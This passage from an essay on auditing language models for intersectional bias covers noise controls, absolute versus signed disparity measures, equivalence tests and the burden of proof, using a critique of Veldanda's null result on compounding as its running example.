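Small groups have large standard errors, so the inflation is worst when an audit includes combined groups with few members. When Lum and colleagues reanalysed US census data, the usual measures showed statistically significant disparities, but their corrected measure didn't. The same inflation occurs in experiments with language models. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, run-to-run noise alone produced an average effect size of about 0.09 standard deviations when the sign of each effect was ignored.

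Veldanda set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. This reduces the noise, but *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, points out that models can still give different answers at that setting. Changing a name also changes the prompt, and models react to small changes in wording. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore includes a control that replaces one Black woman's name with another, such as Keisha with Aaliyah.

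Wording can account for nearly all of an apparent effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. They also retested a published claim that gender and writing style affect the triage advice of two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rewording did, and all five involved colourful language rather than gender. Repeating the same prompt would not have been a sufficient control, because 14 of 24 effects exceeded run-to-run noise but 12 of those 14 didn't exceed the effect of rewording.

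In other audits, identity clearly matters more than wording. Zhang and colleagues inserted the word "Black", "White" or "standing" at the same place in their prompts. On average, "Black" raised the models' score by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that changing identity altered 5.41% of Claude Sonnet 4's judgements of call-centre workers, against a noise baseline of 1.33%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%. The share of a disparity that comes from noise therefore has to be measured for each model and task, and Veldanda's study had no control for it.

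### How noise hides compounding

Noise doesn't simply add a constant amount to an absolute difference. It also makes the measure respond weakly to real effects. In the model from the earlier example, where the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 30 words, suppose that each of two attributes makes an explanation 5 words shorter:

| True effect | Average signed difference | Average absolute difference |
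|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23.9 |
| One attribute | −5 | 24.3 |
| Both attributes, adding | −10 | 25.3 |
| Both attributes, compounding | −20 | 29.1 |

In the last row, the combined effect is twice the additive prediction and four times the effect of one attribute, but the average absolute difference is only a fifth higher than with one attribute. A study with 35 and 365 independent pairs would need an increase of about 9 words to have 80% power, but the increase here is less than 5. The signed difference doesn't have this problem, because positive and negative noise cancel out over many pairs.

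A measure can also miss bias because of how the researchers set up the task. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, began with a pilot in which each medical case included the patient's pain rating. Two of their four models copied that number every time, and the others copied it in 83% and 61% of answers. A copied rating can't reveal bias, so they removed the patients' ratings from the cases before the main experiment. *Instability Floors* (2026), on audits of clinical AI agents, describes a measure that counts only changes between acceptable treatments. That measure would exclude the worst cases, in which a patient's identity leads to pain relief below any acceptable level.

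### Seven scenarios compared with 73 others

The intersectional pairs in Veldanda's study used different scenarios from the single-attribute pairs. Two were about hiring, two about medicine, two about legal judgments and one about credit. If these scenarios happened to produce unusually short or uniform explanations, the intersectional disparities would be small for reasons unrelated to identity, a problem that quartets would have avoided.

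The study also made no additive prediction. It compared intersectional disparities with the disparities for gender, race, age and religion pooled together, so the result doesn't show how any combined group fared relative to the sum of its own two effects. The signed results, which Veldanda reports separately, show why this matters:

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in distinct reasons |
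|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities minus white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older minus younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims minus Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |
| Intersectional minorities minus comparison group | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

An asterisk marks statistically significant differences. Models wrote longer explanations for women than for men, and shorter ones for Muslims than for Christians, although the difference for Muslims could be due to chance. If the two effects add, explanations for Muslim women should be 17.3 − 14.2 = 3.1 words longer than those for Christian men and contain 0.3 fewer reasons. The disparity then nearly disappears without any interaction between gender and religion.

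Suppose that models wrote 10 fewer words for Muslim women than for Christian men. That would be 13.1 words below the additive prediction, a large interaction. But a 10-word gap is smaller than both the gender gap and the religion gap, so comparing absolute sizes would suggest that nothing had compounded.

When two effects point in the same direction, the error is in the opposite direction, because combined groups with only average disparities would have smaller disparities than the sum of the two effects. The similar averages in Veldanda's study could therefore come from compounding, addition, or effects that partly offset each other. We can't tell which from the averages because the paper doesn't list the identities in the seven intersectional templates.

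It is also unclear which differences are disadvantages. A longer explanation may be more helpful, or it may be padded. The longer explanations for women were no more positive in tone.

### What the result does rule out

If length was one of the six measures on which the averages were within 5%, the 95% interval excludes an increase of more than about 24 words assuming the pairs are independent, or more than about 52 words assuming only the templates are. Even this weak null result is therefore evidence against compounding that would nearly triple the average gap of 30 words, as long as the seven intersectional scenarios were otherwise typical.

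Large effects are also less affected by the problem with absolute differences. If models routinely gave combined groups two sentences and everyone else four paragraphs, the gap would far exceed the noise. An employer who feared such an extreme pattern in all five models could take some reassurance from the study.

### How to show that compounding is negligible

An experiment can show that an interaction is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. An ordinary significance test can't show either. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a null result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too sparse or variable to reveal one. Researchers often confuse the two. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of those conclusions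 were based on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test separates the two possibilities. For a hiring model that scores applicants from 0 to 100, it could work like this:

1. Before collecting data, the auditor decides how large an interaction would matter, say 2 points in either direction.
2. The auditor estimates the interaction and calculates its 90% confidence interval.
3. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, the auditor can conclude that any compounding is smaller than 2 points.

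The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, each with a 5% error rate. One rules out interactions below −2 and the other rules out interactions above +2. Together with an ordinary significance test, this gives four possible results:

| Estimated interaction | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 to +0.5 | No | No meaningful compounding |
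| −0.5 | 2.0 | −3.8 to +2.8 | No | Undetermined |
| −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Compounding, but too little to matter |
| −5.0 | 1.0 | −6.6 to −3.4 | Yes | Compounding that matters |

The first two rows have the same estimate and both are null results, but only the first supports a claim of no meaningful compounding.

Veldanda's study could not have shown that any compounding was within ±0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally consider a small effect. Even if all pairs are independent, its 90% interval extends 0.29 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so it would have crossed that limit with an estimate of exactly zero.

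Lakens gives a formula for the sample size needed to compare two groups with 80% power, if the true difference is zero:

*n per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / limit²*

A limit of 0.2 requires about 430 observations per group. The estimate of an interaction has twice the variance, so it requires about 860 observations per cell, or roughly 3,430 in total. If the true interaction is 0.1 instead of zero, about 2,500 per cell are needed, because the estimate will usually be closer to the limit. Using quartets can reduce these numbers.

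An auditor who wants to rule out only harmful compounding, and doesn't mind if a combined group does better than predicted, needs just one of the two tests. With a limit of 0.2 and a true interaction of zero, that test needs about 620 observations per cell.

### Choosing the limit

The conclusion depends heavily on the limit below which an effect counts as negligible. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision, and recommend that researchers publish their reasons for the limit they choose. In an audit, this could mean asking how many extra rejections among 1,000 applicants would justify replacing the model. Lakens proposes that researchers with no better basis for a limit use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That is a poor rule for an audit because the smallest studies would get the most lenient limits. An auditor with seven templates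 could declare differences of one standard deviation negligible.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses an equivalence test for interactions to check whether the value job seekers place on safeguards changes with a hiring system's error rate. The researchers set a limit of ±0.05 in advance. The interaction for a right to appeal was +0.001 and passed because its whole interval, from −0.020 to +0.022, was inside the limit. The interaction for human involvement was −0.046, also inside the limit, but it failed because its interval extended to −0.067. The interaction for a bias audit passed with an upper bound of 0.032, but would have failed under a limit of 0.03.

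In their main experiments, Young and Matthews set limits for the differences between individual groups. They had 17 model configurations rate pain from 0 to 10 in 50 clinician-written cases, with the patient presented as each combination of four races and two sexes. They compared every other group with white men and used the case, not the individual answer, as the unit of analysis. Their limit was 1 point, half the change that patients typically consider important. All 238 differences met this limit and would also have met one of 0.253 points.

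The paper describes no test for an interaction, but its result limits how large one could be. The interaction for Black women is their difference from white men, minus the differences of white women and Black men from white men. If none of these three differences is larger than 0.253 points, the interaction can't be larger than 3 × 0.253, or about 0.76 points. Each of the three limits could be wrong, so this bound is less certain than any one of them.

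The same calculation is of little use for the decision to offer an opioid, because the smallest limit that covered every difference was 16.3 percentage points, so an interaction could be as large as 49 points. In a smaller experiment with six cases, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points in opioid recommendations between individual groups. They say that they detected no difference in the opioid results, but that this doesn't prove there is none.

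### Who has to prove the point

When the data are inconclusive, someone still has to decide whether to use the model. The optimist and the pessimist described by Himmelreich and colleagues use the following rules, where *c* is the minimum performance level required for every group, *m* is the measured accuracy for one group and SE is its standard error:

- **the optimist** rejects the model only if *m* + 1.64 × SE is below *c*
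- **the pessimist** accepts the model only if *m* − 1.64 × SE is above *c*.

In the cell where a model was right for 15 of 25 people, *m* is 60% and SE is 9.8 percentage points. The optimist would accept any required level up to 76%, the pessimist only up to 44%. With 2,500 people and the same accuracy, these limits would be about 62% and 58%, and the choice between the two tests would rarely matter.

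These tests concern a minimum level of performance, but the same choice arises with compounding. An optimist assumes compounding is negligible until a test shows otherwise, and so accepts the null result in Veldanda's study. A pessimist assumes meaningful compounding exists until the data rule it out, and so requires an equivalence test or its one-sided version, which the study doesn't pass.

Himmelreich and colleagues say the burden of proof should depend on the ethical risks of how the model will be used. Statistics can't determine which side should carry it. A pessimistic standard makes sense for a tool that decides who sees a doctor first, but for one that suggests headlines, the standard's drawbacks could outweigh the harm it prevents.

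The optimist's test also creates a perverse incentive, because a developer can pass it by collecting little data. When Himmelreich and colleagues tested this on standard fairness datasets, the optimist's score usually rose with more data. But they retrained the models on the larger datasets, which tended to make the models better. Asking a finished language model more questions during an audit doesn't improve it, so the incentive to ask few remains.

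### Penalties that only add

Even convincing evidence that disparities don't compound would not show that a model is fair. If a hiring model takes 5 points off women's scores and 4 points off Black applicants' scores, and the penalties add, Black women lose 9 points. The interaction is zero, but Black women are still the worst-off group. With a pass mark of 70, a Black woman whose qualifications merit a score of 78 would be rejected, while a white woman or a Black man with the same qualifications would pass.

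The lack of an interaction matters mainly for how a developer corrects the disparities. If the penalties add exactly, the developer can correct for gender and race separately. Removing the 5-point penalty for women and the 4-point penalty for Black applicants leaves Black women with no penalty. If Black women lose 12 points instead, the same two corrections leave them 3 points behind. Separate corrections also have to use the scale on which the effects add, and each has to work equally well for every combination of gender and race. An instruction to ignore gender might work for white applicants and fail for Black ones, which would create an interaction.

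Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, prove when fairness on each attribute guarantees fairness for every combination. They measure disparities as logarithms of ratios, so adding two disparities means multiplying the ratios. Their result requires two conditions:

1. The attributes are independent of each other in the population.
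2. They are also independent among people who received the same decision.

If both conditions hold, the widest disparity between combined groups is no larger than the sum of the widest disparities for each attribute. For example, if men's and women's acceptance rates differ by a factor of at most 1.25, as do their rejection rates, and the equivalent limit for race is 1.2, then combined groups can differ by a factor of at most 1.5. If there is no disparity on any single attribute, there is none between combined groups.

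A balanced prompt experiment can ensure the first condition but not the second. In the fairness gerrymandering example, race and gender are independent in the population, but everyone accepted is a Black man or a white woman. Among the people accepted, race therefore perfectly predicts gender, so the guarantee fails.

Molina and Loiseau say that their conditions almost never hold by chance. For a yes-or-no decision and two independent attributes with two values each, the conditions require both acceptance rates and rejection rates to follow the ratio prediction exactly, which is possible only if at least one of the attributes has no effect. An auditor therefore can't use the theorem to avoid checking the combined groups.

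### When the average hides one group

A null result for combined groups as a whole can hide serious compounding in one of them. Veldanda's study averaged each measure over all seven intersectional templates and all five models. If compounding widened the length gap by 70 words in one template and not at all in the other six, the average would rise by only 10 words. That template would need an increase of about 227 words to raise the average by 32 words, the smallest increase the study could reliably detect.

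The same dilution can happen across models. If disparities compounded in only one model, the four without compounding would dilute the effect in the pooled result, and a company that uses only that model would get no warning. The average gap in length did differ between models, at 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same scenario.

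Signed averages can hide compounding too, because extra penalties for one combined group can cancel extra benefits for another. An auditor who wants to claim that no group faces meaningful compounding therefore has to report an interaction and a confidence interval for each combination, and every interval has to fall inside the limit. This takes more data than a test of the average. If six combinations have no interaction and each is tested independently with 80% power, the chance that all six pass is only 26%.
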